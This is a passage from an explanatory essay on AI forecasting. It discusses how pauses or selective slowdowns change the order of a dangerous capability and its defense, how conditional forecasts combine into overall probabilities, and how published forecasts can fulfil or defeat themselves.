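|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months without a defense |
| Pause both for 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months without a defense |
| Run both at half speed | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months without a defense |
| Slow only the dangerous ability to half speed | 36 months | 24 months | Defense arrives 12 months earlier |

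All three policies change the date of the dangerous ability, but only the last one changes the order. A uniform slowdown keeps the order the same and lengthens the dangerous gap, so slowing everything down may not be safer, at least if the defense also depends on AI progress.

Most people who want a slowdown hope that other work will continue in the meantime. Anthropic says a pause would give society and AI safety research time to catch up. Governments could also build vaccine factories or improve security. If this work continues, even a complete pause in AI training delays only some milestones, so it can change their order. A claim about the order of two milestones is therefore safest when the same force drives both and nobody can delay just one of them.

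Forecasters can separate the technical question from the political one by stating conditions. For example, the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. To get an overall probability from such a forecast, one also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone despite one. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

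Conditional forecasts are more useful to governments, which can partly decide whether the condition holds. But they are easier to excuse when they fail. If a milestone predicted for 2027 doesn't arrive that year, forecasters might point to a two-week pause at one company and claim that their condition wasn't met. They should say in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies must take part, before it counts as breaking the condition.

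### Forecasts that change the outcome

Expectations can also affect the pace of research. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts can speed up development by attracting money and talented researchers, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment. Their main example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore observed a trend in the number of components on a chip, and the semiconductor industry then used it to plan research and investment. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that did not keep up with the trend would fall behind.

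OpenAI's targets may be a similar case. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and the company said it met that deadline. Part of this success may reflect good forecasting, but OpenAI also chose the target, did the work and judged the result. Its March 2028 target for an automated researcher will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

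Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own prediction of revolution by publishing his account of capitalism's weaknesses, because capitalists could read it and change their practices. A prediction of AGI in 2027 might persuade governments to restrict AI, which would delay AGI, or persuade investors to fund more data centers, which would bring it forward. Nobody can say in general which effect will be larger.

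Relative claims don't avoid this problem. Suppose a forecaster warns that AI will be able to help create pathogens before anyone has adequate defenses, and a government responds by funding the defenses early enough that they are ready first. The forecast will turn out to be false, although it was useful and may have been right when it was made. To score it fairly, one would have to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.
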